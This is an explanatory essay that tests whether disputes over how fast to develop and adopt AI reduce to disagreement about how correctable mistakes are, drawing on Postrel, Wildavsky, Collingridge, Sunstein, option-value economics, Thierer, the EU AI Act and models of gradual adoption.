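# Does reversibility or speed divide cautious and dynamist views of AI?

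## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The reversibility claim is a proposed explanation of why people disagree over how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should move. It holds that people would mostly agree on pace if they agreed on how correctable AI mistakes are. A mistake is correctable when people can notice it, stop it and repair it without too much harm or expense before it spreads too far. Pace can mean how fast companies develop AI systems, how fast they release them, or how fast people and firms adopt them, and someone may want one of these to be slow and another fast.

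Advocates of caution think some AI development or deployment should wait until people know more about its safety. Dynamists think open experiment, competition and correcting mistakes after they happen are better ways to handle new technology than central control.

A dispute from 2023 illustrates the claim. Part of the AI policy world wanted governments to license the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The push was short-lived, and Helen Toner, in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), counts it among the safety proposals that put control ahead of experiment. The dispute can be read as one about the speed of development, since a licence takes time and people differ over how much delay they will accept. It can also be read as one about what happens once a bad model exists. Requiring permission in advance would add very little if a government could find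 the harm and withdraw the model within a week, but a penalty afterwards would come too late if the model could do lasting damage before anyone noticed. Two people who generally want the same speed of development could therefore disagree about licensing because they disagree about whether the harm could be undone.

### Dynamism and stasis

The dynamist view takes its name from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which describes politics as a contest between dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", and stasis, a regulated world whose supporters prize stability and control. In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2021) reprints, Postrel names two opponents of the dynamist: reactionaries, who want rules that ban change, and technocrats, who want rules that control its outcomes. A licence for AI training is a technocrat's rule because it allows change once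 an authority has approved it.

Postrel has nothing against rules as such. In *The Bonds of Life*, an essay in Reason, she gives five marks of the rules she favours. Dynamist rules

1. let individuals and groups act on what they themselves know;
2. apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways;
3. allow commitments that are credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable;
4. protect criticism, competition and feedback;
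5. set a framework within which people can build competing and more specific rules.

The list rests on the idea that no authority knows enough to plan results. Postrel's example is Habitat, an online world that Chip Morningstar and his colleagues built in 1985 for the Commodore 64 home computer. The designers wrote the rules and could change them instantly, yet a few players found a machine that sold dolls for 75 tokens and another, in a different region, that bought them for 100. They put the profit into a bigger trade in crystal balls, and the money supply grew fivefold overnight. Postrel's example of specific rules inside a broader framework comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. Overfishing threatened their stocks in the 1970s. Their cooperative experimented for more than a decade before it settled on a rota that gives each boat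 two turns a year at every site, an arrangement that national law allowed.

Speed has little to do with any of this. Postrel even writes that good rules change slowly. She wants people to be able to try something, see how it turns out and adjust. The Alanya cooperative could spend ten years adjusting because there were still fish at the end, and Habitat's players lost only tokens to inflation. Anyone who generalises from such cases assumes that there will be time to adjust, and that assumption is the textual basis for reading dynamism as a view about correction.

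### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already turned trial and error into a theory of safety. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Under anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage, for example by banning a drug until its maker has proved it safe. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes the book's definition of resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". A drug industry that can respond quickly to a new disease has this capacity.

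Wildavsky had worked out much of the position by April 1979, when he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that demanding guarantees against error would stop every new activity, nuclear or not, because first models are rarely reliable and people remove their faults through use. But he thought that relying on resilience alone would overload people's capacity to respond. Society should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they arose. He therefore favored variety in energy policy, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry.

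According to Short's (1990) review essay, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation in the book only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Where they lack either kind of knowledge, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because precautions against the wrong danger use up resources and can cause harm themselves.

This test depends on what people know about a danger, not on whether they could undo the harm. That is awkward for the reversibility claim, because someone who applied the test strictly would still lean towards resilience when facing a danger that nobody understands and nobody could reverse. Wildavsky agrees in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but harm can be large without being permanent. The book is one of the main sources of dynamist thinking about risk, and its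 position depends mainly on knowledge.

Short accepted much of Wildavsky's argument but thought he took it too far. Scientists often discover long-standing hazards through monitoring that governments set up in advance, so resilience can depend on earlier anticipation. Wildavsky also added up harms and benefits across a whole society, and Short objected that this offers little to people who suffer from others' errors.

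### Three senses of "irreversible"

Anticipation resembles the precautionary principle in law, a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible harm before anyone has proven it. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They may still consider what the measures cost. A strict version, which Wildavsky attacked as "trial without error", would forbid an activity until its sponsor had shown it to be harmless.

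The Rio Declaration does not define "irreversible". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who favours a special precautionary rule for irreversible harm, tries to define it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). In one sense everything is irreversible, because if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can't get the afternoon back, but that sense is useless for policy. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, depending on what it would cost to put things back. For practical purposes, a step or loss is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it would cost more than anyone would pay.

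Sunstein's economic conception of irreversibility is lost flexibility. A decision can close off choices that people would have liked to keep while they learned more. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that keeps later choices open. Sunstein observes that where law or custom makes divorce hard, a couple has reason to do far more before the wedding to keep their freedom of choice. A hospital that dismissed its radiologists after buying an AI system would also lose flexibility. It could hire and train new ones, but that would cost money and take some years. People can at least try to estimate the value of lost flexibility and weigh it against the gains from going faster.

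Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility is the loss of something unique. When people mourn an extinct species, they mean that nothing else will replace it, as well as that the monetary loss is large. Sunstein argues that people do not value such a thing in the way they value money. Its value is still not infinite, since people will pay only a limited amount to protect an endangered species. *Irreversibility* (2010) applies both conceptions to public health, with the overuse of antibiotics as one example.

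After either kind of loss, someone is still left to regret it and choose better next time, but ruin ends all further learning. Human extinction is the clearest example. Lock-in, a lasting state in which nobody can change the rulers, values or institutions, comes close to ruin because people may survive and learn a great deal but be unable to act on what they learn.

Trial and error offers no defence against ruin, and Wildavsky's own principles suggest why. Under his "rule of sacrifice", as Short reports it, the whole stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail. That is an argument for letting firms, towns or single products fail, but not for taking a risk that the whole bears at once. He added that backups help only if they fail independently of one another. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky parodied the refusal of risk by comparing it to a gangster film in which "your first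 mistake will be your last", but that description is accurate where ruin is possible.

### The four steps of correction

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, treated correction as the aim of controlling technology. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) sets out what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. His example is the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have foreseen its effect on city air. That effect was obvious decades later, when cars were everywhere.

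Collingridge thought better forecasts were a hopeless remedy. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes him describing such a decision as one where people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply", and where the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense.

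Croy pointed out that following the advice to choose the more correctable path requires some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be, and Collingridge had ruled out that foresight. Correctability costs money, and early on nobody can say how much of it to buy. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have put a price on monitoring for it either. Croy concluded, more mildly, that the alternatives under development should always include some that are easy to correct. He also named slow development as one way to make a technology more correctable.

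Correction requires people to notice that something is wrong, trace the harm to its cause, be able to stop it, and be willing to stop it. Each of these four steps can fail even when the others succeed.

Noticing errors is the purpose of what Collingridge called monitoring, a continuing search for error in the real consequences of a decision. Tracing an error to its cause is harder when the experts have misjudged that cause. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), recall that the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s led to an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. A doctor who trusted that threshold would have looked for a cause other than lead when a patient exposed to less than that amount fell ill.

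The ability to stop a technology depends on how much people have built around it. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Genus and Stirling list the features Collingridge found in inflexible projects such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure.

People may be unwilling to reverse a technology even when they can. Collingridge blamed competition, which can lead rivals to perfect one design and neglect the alternatives, and dogmatism, in which people with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Judge Stephen Breyer described a similar reluctance in a 1989 environmental case that Sunstein discusses, writing of a psychological "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built".

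### Why speed and reversibility are linked

The four steps take time, and a mistake spreads while people work through them. Suppose a company sells an AI bookkeeping system with a fault that corrupts its customers' accounts. Customers notice after 10 days. Engineers need 6 more days to trace the errors to the system and another 3 to build a way to switch off the faulty part. The company then argues for 5 days about whether to use it. Correction takes 24 days in all. Suppose also that accountants can repair the damage at tolerable cost if the fault has reached fewer than 1,000 firms.

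If 25 firms adopt the system each day, the fault has reached 600 of them when the correction comes, and the mistake is still correctable. If 50 firms adopt it each day, the fault has reached 1,200, and the mistake is no longer correctable. The two cases differ only in the pace of adoption, since the fault and the engineers are the same.

In symbols, let *r* be the number of firms that adopt the system each day, let *n*, *t*, *a* and *w* be the days that go on noticing, tracing, becoming able to stop and becoming willing to stop, and let *L* be the number of firms at which repair costs too much. With steady adoption the mistake is correctable when

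*r* × (*n* + *t* + *a* + *w*) < *L*.

A lower *r* satisfies the condition, and so does a shorter correction. The table adds two variations on the fast case.

| Case | Firms per day | Days to correct | Firms reached | Correctable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 25 | 10 + 6 + 3 + 5 = 24 | 600 | Yes |
| Fast adoption | 50 | 10 + 6 + 3 + 5 = 24 | 1,200 | No |
| Fast adoption, with an off switch and rules for its use ready beforehand | 50 | 10 + 6 + 0 + 0 = 16 | 800 | Yes |
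| Fast adoption, where customers notice once the fault has reached 250 firms | 50 | 5 + 6 + 3 + 5 = 19 | 950 | Yes |

The last row supports an argument for speed. If people learn of a fault only after it has struck enough users, faster adoption brings the warning sooner and slower adoption postpones it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, makes the general point in *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of Wildavsky's ideas, when it says that a bicycle can be steadier at speed. Here, though, the faster warning saves only five days, which is barely enough, and it saves none if the fault stays hidden for a fixed period however many firms use the system.

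Steady adoption is also a generous assumption. If the number of affected firms doubled every five days, the company's five days of argument alone would double the damage. In the most extreme cases, a mistake passes the limit on the first day. Nobody can take back a published secret, for example, however slow adoption is, so all that matters is whether and when to publish it.

### The claim as a test

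The reversibility claim can now be stated so that evidence could refute it. Suppose two people disagree about the pace of some step in AI. If they come to agree on how long the four steps of correction would take, and on how far a mistake could spread before it was no longer worth repairing, at every pace under discussion, then they will mostly agree on the pace. The words "at every pace" are necessary because the same mistake can be correctable at one pace and not at another, as the bookkeeping example shows.

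If the claim is true, agreement on correctability should end the dispute or shrink it to something minor. We should also see cautious people accept a fast pace where they think mistakes are easy to undo, and dynamists accept waiting where they think mistakes are permanent. Someone giving the same advice in both kinds of case would be evidence against the claim.

The test can go wrong in two ways. First, irreversible harms are often large, so a person who turns cautious about one may be reacting to its size. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody takes special precautions against it. A fair comparison keeps the size and likelihood of the harm fixed and varies only the chance of undoing it. Second, the definition of "correctable" includes the phrases "tolerable cost" and "too far". Both sides have to set figures for these before the test, because if each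 can adjust them to suit itself, any dispute that remains will count as a hidden disagreement about correctability, and the claim can never fail.

The claim has four rivals, each giving another reason people might still disagree after agreeing on all of this. The rivals are compatible with one another, and because the claim includes the word "mostly", any of them could be partly true even if the claim is correct.

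One rival explanation is that the two sides disagree about how people learn about a technology's harms. Learning by doing happens only when the technology is in real use, while lab learning comes from tests and research without wide use. Two people could agree about what would happen if a faulty system were released today and still disagree about whether waiting a year would teach anyone anything. Wildavsky's dispute with his opponents was largely of this kind.

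People also differ in what they count as a loss. Delay harms people too, and someone who sees a death that an earlier cure would have prevented as an irreversible loss will weigh delay against speed differently from someone who looks only at the technology's harms. Short's complaint about fairness is also relevant, because people can agree on the total damage but disagree about whether it may fall on those who never chose the risk.

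Trust in those who hold power is easy to confuse with correctability, because the fourth step already covers whether the people in charge would be willing to stop a harmful system. But a person can oppose a licence solely because they fear officials would use the same authority to favour a friendly company or shut out a competitor, which is a separate concern. Trust can also concern future generations. Wildavsky wrote in 1979 that the more people trust those generations to choose wisely, the more they can rely on resilience.

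The remaining alternative explanation is that people disagree about how likely harm is. Suppose two people agree that a certain catastrophe would be irreversible and 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay. Both think waiting a year would remove the risk, but one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 if AI goes ahead now, and the other puts it at 1 in 10,000. For the first person, the expected harm from going ahead is 100 times the harm from waiting. For the second, it is a tenth of the harm from waiting. The first will want to wait and the second will want to go ahead, even though they agree about reversibility.

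## Sunstein's rule for irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every course of action. If he is right, the principle doesn't favour people who want AI to go slower, though it appears to. One strict version is the Wingspread statement, which came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Racine, Wisconsin. Under it, people should take precautions against a threat to health or the environment even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof. The mild version in the Rio Declaration requires much less.

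Sunstein objects that regulation and doing nothing both create risks. Suppose a hospital wants to let an AI system read chest scans. The system may miss tumours that a radiologist would have caught. Without it, patients wait weeks for a radiologist, and some tumours grow in the meantime. Nobody can prove either arrangement safe, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both using the system and doing without it. Sunstein concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

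Sunstein says people still find the precautionary principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They feel the loss of something they have more keenly than a gain they never receive, so a tumour that the AI system misses counts for more than one it would have found had it been used. They also attend to dangers that come easily to mind, which is why air travel worries the public more than heat waves do. Some people invoke precaution because they profit from it, and Sunstein mentions European farmers who use it against American competitors with genetically modified crops. He accepts that a low chance of disaster can justify a good deal of spending, as it does with terrorism, but thinks regulators need some way to tell when.

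### Two narrower rules

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes two replacements for the precautionary principle. One, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is. Under it, regulators should buy an "option" to prevent the harm later.

The term comes from finance. An investor may buy land that contains gold even though mining it would lose money at today's costs, because the owner can start mining if costs fall. The purchase can be sensible even if nobody ever mines the gold. Regulators usually keep their options open by taking a precaution. For example, an agency that leaves a forest standing for ten years gives up ten years of timber income but can still choose whether to fell it. American law already has a similar requirement. As Sunstein notes, the National Environmental Policy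 Act makes federal agencies discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources", and courts insist that they do so before making the commitment.

Sunstein describes the attitude behind the rule as "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". By "act" he means "take precautions", so a company that holds back an AI model is acting, while a government that holds back a law is waiting. Either may be keeping its choices open, depending on whether releasing the model or passing the law would be hard to undo. Sunstein accepts that regulation can cause irreversible harm too.

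The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle concerns the size of the loss. Regulators following it should take special precautions against the worst outcome when it would be a catastrophe. Sunstein's reasons are that people fail to appreciate how much an enormous loss matters even when it is unlikely, and that sometimes nobody can estimate how likely it is. Economists call the second condition Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

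A harm can fall under one rule and not the other. The extinction of an obscure beetle is permanent but not catastrophic, whereas a financial crash set off by AI trading systems could ruin millions of people even if the economy recovered within a decade. Keeping an option open makes most sense when people expect to know more later, but a precaution against catastrophe can make sense even if nobody ever learns more.

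The hard part of the catastrophe rule is deciding how much to give up. One answer is the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take B. Following John Rawls, Gardiner restricts the rule to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

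In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein discusses Gardiner's argument and AI. He finds that Gardiner's conditions make the maximin rule nearly trivial, since anyone would pay a tiny amount to remove a possible catastrophe, while real policies cost more. Removing AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the condition that people care little about the gains plainly fails. Gardiner had thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and Jon Elster had thought the same of nuclear power, but Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date.

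Sunstein prefers to avoid the problem where he can. Suppose some use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, with no way to assign odds within that range. A ban would be a mistake because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This comparison fails once the range of possible costs includes human extinction, which is the case that most worries advocates of caution.

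### The valley

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 why an option to prevent permanent harm has value. They studied whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it will be worth in its natural state.

Suppose the owner of a valley can develop it now or wait. Developing now brings a gain of 1. Later, development will bring a further gain of 4 or a loss of 4, with equal odds, and by then the owner will know which. An owner who has waited can still develop at that point if the news is good. If development is permanent, the two choices are worth

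- develop now: 1 + ½ × 4 − ½ × 4 = 1
- wait: 0 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

so the owner should wait. If the owner can undo the development for free, bad news costs nothing, and developing now is worth 1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 3. Waiting is still worth 2. The odds and the payoffs are the same as before. Only reversibility has changed, and the best choice has switched from waiting to developing.

Restoring a valley usually costs something. If it costs *c*, developing now is worth 3 − *c*/2, because the owner pays only when the news is bad.

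| Cost of undoing the development | Develop now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Develop |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | Develop |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | Wait |
| 4 or more | 1 | 2 | Wait |

The choice changes when restoration costs 2. If it costs more than 4, the owner would rather bear the loss than pay for restoration, so the development is permanent in practice even though someone could physically undo it.

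This is the best case for the reversibility claim, but it depends on even odds. Let *p* be the chance of good news. If development is free to undo, developing now beats waiting by 1 whatever *p* is, so two owners who agree on this will both build even if they disagree about the odds. If development is permanent, developing now is worth 8*p* − 3 and waiting is worth 4*p*, so developing is better only when *p* is above ¾. An owner who puts the chance of good news at 60 percent will wait, and one who puts it at 90 percent will build, though both know the result is permanent. In this model, agreeing about reversibility is certain to end the dispute only when both sides agree that development is free to undo.

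An owner who followed the maximin rule would ignore *p*. The worst result of permanent development is a net loss of 3 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so the owner would wait even if good news were 99 percent likely.

### What the option is worth

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of staying flexible quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define it as the gain from being able to learn about the future, given that one has not developed yet. In symbols, if *D* and *P* are the later payoffs from developing and preserving,

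quasi-option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]),

where E means the average over what might happen. The left-hand term is the value of choosing after the news arrives, and the right-hand term is the value of choosing before. In the valley these are 2 and 0, so the quasi-option value is 2. It can never be negative, since someone who sees the news first can always make the choice they would have made without it. Nor does it depend on a dislike of risk.

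Fisher and Hanemann applied the idea to a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year, and breeders might produce a perennial crop from it if its habitat survived. In their partly hypothetical figures, preservation had a 1 in 4 chance of yielding any benefit, and developing the land had a 9 in 10 chance. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. The option value was $0.328 billion, so development was worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. Irreversibility therefore raised the threshold for development, but a profitable enough project could still go ahead.

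A second idea of option value comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on when a firm should build a factory whose cost it cannot recover. Their option value is what the firm gains from being able to postpone the decision instead of having to decide now or never. In the valley, the best plan is worth 2 with the right to wait and 1 without it, so the option to postpone is worth 1. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two values are formally equivalent. He is right that both require new information and the freedom to use it. But his proof relies on terms cancelling, which they do only if waiting would be at least as good as developing even without the prospect of news, and in the valley it would not be. There, the immediate gain from developing would have to exceed 2 to justify building now, but the owner should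 pay at most 1 for the right to wait. Sunstein's regulator needs to know the second figure because she is buying an option.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Fisher and Hanemann assume that the owner learns the same amount whether or not anyone has developed the land, and they call this assumption "very important". It fits wild corn better than it fits other technologies, because botanists discover the corn's uses by studying it and would learn nothing from a road through its habitat.

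Suppose the valley's owner is unsure that waiting will bring any news. If the chance of news is *q*, waiting is worth 2*q* and permanent development is still worth 1, so waiting is better only if *q* is above ½. If the owner can learn the truth only by building, waiting is worth nothing and the owner should build, even though the development is still permanent. People who agree about irreversibility can therefore disagree about pace because they differ on how likely a delay is to bring news.

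Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, point out that the original model allowed only full development or none. Later economists found that the case for holding back can fail when some development yields information. If building on a tenth of the valley revealed the truth about all of it, the trial would be worth 0.1 + ½ × 4 − ½ × 0.4 = 1.9, even though the owner could never restore that tenth. That is far better than developing everything at once and nearly as good as learning the truth for free. The usual argument for a limited release of an AI system is learning by doing, and such a release resembles this trial if its harms stay within the group that uses the system.

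Waiting does not always reduce uncertainty either. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes little evidence that uncertainty about global warming, acid rain and the loss of species is going away. People's estimates keep changing without converging.

### When the safeguard is permanent

Pindyck's main point is that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Damage may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. But the cost of preventing it may be permanent too, which is a reason to wait. A power company that installs scrubbers on its chimneys, for example, cannot get its money back if the smoke proves harmless. A conventional comparison of costs and benefits leaves out both effects.

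Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) later illustrated the timing problem with a two-period model. A small example of that kind reverses the valley case. Smoke is either harmless or harmful, with equal odds. Harmful smoke does damage of 1 this year and 5 afterwards. Scrubbers cost a non-refundable 2 and stop all damage once installed. Installing them now costs less than never installing them, which has an expected cost of 3. Waiting a year and installing them only if the smoke proves harmful is better still, with an expected cost of ½ × (1 + 2) = 1.5. If the company could return unneeded scrubbers for a full refund, installing them now would be best, at an expected cost of 1. If the first year's damage were 3 instead of 1, waiting would cost an expected 2.5, so the company should install them now even without a refund.

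The same holds for AI safeguards. A testing requirement that lapses unless legislators renew it is like a scrubber with a refund, while an agency or rule that nobody can get rid of is like a scrubber without one. Anyone who applies Sunstein's rule to AI has to ask how reversible both the harm and the precaution are.

Economists have not found a general answer to which effect is stronger. Pindyck reports that Charles Kolstad studied a pollutant that stays in the environment permanently and found that faster learning lowered initial emissions when cutting them involved no sunk cost, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would predict. If the cost was at least partly sunk, uncertainty could either raise or lower early emissions. Kolstad reached the same general result in a two-period model in 1996.

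In Pindyck's own basic model, uncertainty about the future cost of pollution favours delay. Society adopts a permanent policy once the cost of pollution reaches a certain level, and uncertainty multiplies the level that a conventional analysis would set by γ/(γ − 1). If the cost has no upward or downward trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²),

where *r* is the discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the cost. With a discount rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, γ is 2, so society should wait until pollution is twice as costly as the conventional level. With a volatility of 40 percent it should wait until pollution is about 3.7 times as costly.

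Saphores and Carr get the opposite advice by making people uncertain about how much pollutant will build up. When this uncertainty is small, the risk of permanent damage favors acting early and sunk prevention costs favor waiting, and neither always outweighs the other. When it is large enough, society should cut emissions immediately. Damage in their model rises faster than the amount of pollutant, so greater uncertainty raises the expected damage. An advocate of caution and a dynamist could each accurately cite a model from this literature in support of their view. For AI, much depends on whether harm grows in proportion to a system's use or faster.

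We can learn little about ruin from these results, because an option is worth nothing if nobody is left to use it. Pindyck mentions a model by Urvashi Narain and Fisher in which accumulating pollution raises the chance of a catastrophe that permanently reduces human welfare to zero. He says this kind of uncertainty simply raises the effective discount rate, since people who may not survive have less reason to value the future.

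### Thierer's exception

If the reversibility claim is right, dynamists ought to accept waiting when harm is permanent. Adam Thierer, an American policy writer, is a useful test because he defends the dynamist view of AI. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues for permissionless innovation, under which people may generally try new technologies without first proving them safe. He quotes Postrel's description of mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation" and wants society to handle them afterwards through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

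Thierer would still allow the most extreme precautionary controls, but only for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Read literally, the "or" means that any one of these properties is enough, including irreversibility. That seems too broad an exception for someone with his views, since nearly every new product brings some harm that is highly probable but trivial. If he means that a harm must have several of these properties, an improbable catastrophe might not qualify even if it were permanent.

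Thierer thinks autonomous weapons meet the test and says some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already meet it. He compares these cases to nuclear and chemical technology, which governments have long restricted. Unlike the others, profiling does harm that is at least partly correctable, because a court can free a person whom the police arrested by mistake and clear their record. Thierer's concern about profiling probably has more to do with police power than with irreversibility.

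Thierer places the vast majority of AI outside the exception. He argues that most algorithmic failures will be mundane and hard to foresee, and that designers constantly revise their systems, so experience will reveal the faults and show people how to fix them. He wrote this in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His test does not fix the list of dangerous uses, so the list could grow as evidence came in.

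The exception is good evidence that Thierer's preference for speed depends on mistakes being correctable, as the claim predicts. Wildavsky had made a similar exception, wanting society to guard in advance against the most dangerous evils. But a dynamist can easily accept an exception if he expects hardly anything to fall under it, and two writers are too few to show what all dynamists think.

Thierer and Sunstein also differ on how much must be known about a harm before they accept precaution. Sunstein's option is for harms that regulators do not yet understand. Thierer accepts precaution for weapons because it is "abundantly clear" that their unrestricted use would be catastrophic. Elsewhere he says that critics must prove a risk with a cost-benefit analysis, not just hypothesize it.

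Suppose an AI model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Sunstein and Thierer could agree that a pandemic would be irreversible and that the evidence about the model was thin. Sunstein's rule would then support a delay for testing, if the delay's downsides were small enough. Thierer's standard would require critics to prove more before the government could impose a delay. The two would disagree about pace because they set different burdens of proof, even though they agreed about whether the harm could be undone.

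### Reversibility in the EU's AI Act

The European Union wrote reversibility into its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and developers of these systems must meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight before selling them. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the list if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already on it. Among other factors, the Commission must consider how easily people could correct or reverse the system's outcomes with the technical means available.

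This looks close to the test that Thierer and Sunstein both recognise, but it will rarely distinguish one candidate use from another. The test separates harm that is easily undone, such as a bad song recommendation, from harm that may be permanent, such as wrongly denying someone urgent medical care. Under Article 7, however, outcomes with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily corrected or reversed, and those are the only harms for which the Commission can add a use.

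Suppose an AI system rejects a loan application because of the applicant's ethnic origin, and the bank discovers the error the next day, apologises and grants the loan. Thierer could cite this as a mistake that people corrected after the fact. Under Article 7, the harm would still count as hard to reverse, because discrimination violates a fundamental right. A dynamist and a European regulator could agree on the facts, including how long the repair took and what it cost, and still classify the harm differently.

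## Two economic models of how fast to adopt AI

The owner of the valley learned whether development would pay by waiting. Economists disagree about whether society can learn about AI's harms in the same way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it can and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that people discover the harms by using AI, which often favours faster adoption. In both models, a single planner chooses the pace of adoption for the whole of society. The degree of reversibility is an explicit assumption in each, so we can hold it fixed and see whether the best pace still changes.

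### Learning as time passes

The economy in Acemoglu and Lensman's model has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or AI. AI improves faster, so the gain from switching to it grows every year. But AI may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random date, and every year without one makes people more confident that it will never happen.

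When a disaster strikes, the planner returns every sector she can to the old technology, but some sectors are stuck with AI. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop pupils using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. They assume that a stuck sector does damage in proportion to AI's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

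Call the damage a stuck sector does, divided by what it produces with AI, its damage multiple. If AI suits all sectors equally well and every multiple is at least 1, the planner should switch a sector to AI once its multiple is below

*L* = 1 + (ρ − *g*) × [(1 − 1/*R*)/(μ × *a* × *s*) − (1/*R*)/(ρ − *h*)].

Here *R* is the quality of AI divided by that of the old technology, *g* and *h* are their yearly growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *a* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and *s* is the chance that a sector is stuck. As time passes, *R* rises and μ falls. Both changes raise *L*, so the planner starts with the least dangerous sectors and ends with the most dangerous.

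In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser harms as well. A disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of all sectors are stuck when it does, and damage multiples range evenly from 1 to 5. They compare an AI that grows by 2.6 percent a year with one that grows by 3.8 percent. Their formula gives these dates:

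| | AI grows 2.6% a year | AI grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Share of sectors using AI in year 30 | 29% | 14% |
| Half of sectors use AI | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| Last sectors switch | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption is slow in both cases and speeds up only after a long period without a disaster. If none has happened by year 30, the chance that one is still to come has fallen from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

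### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Surprisingly, the table shows that society should take longer to finish adopting the better technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. First, damage grows with AI's abilities, so being stuck with a fast-growing AI is worse. Second, when output will grow quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay at the start loses relatively little of that value.

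The effect is large because the present value of a permanent loss depends heavily on how fast the loss grows. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss of 1 this year that grows by 2.6 percent a year forever has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, its present value is 500. A year's delay, by contrast, loses only that year's extra output. As AI's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the present value of a permanent loss grows without limit and the best rate of adoption falls to zero.

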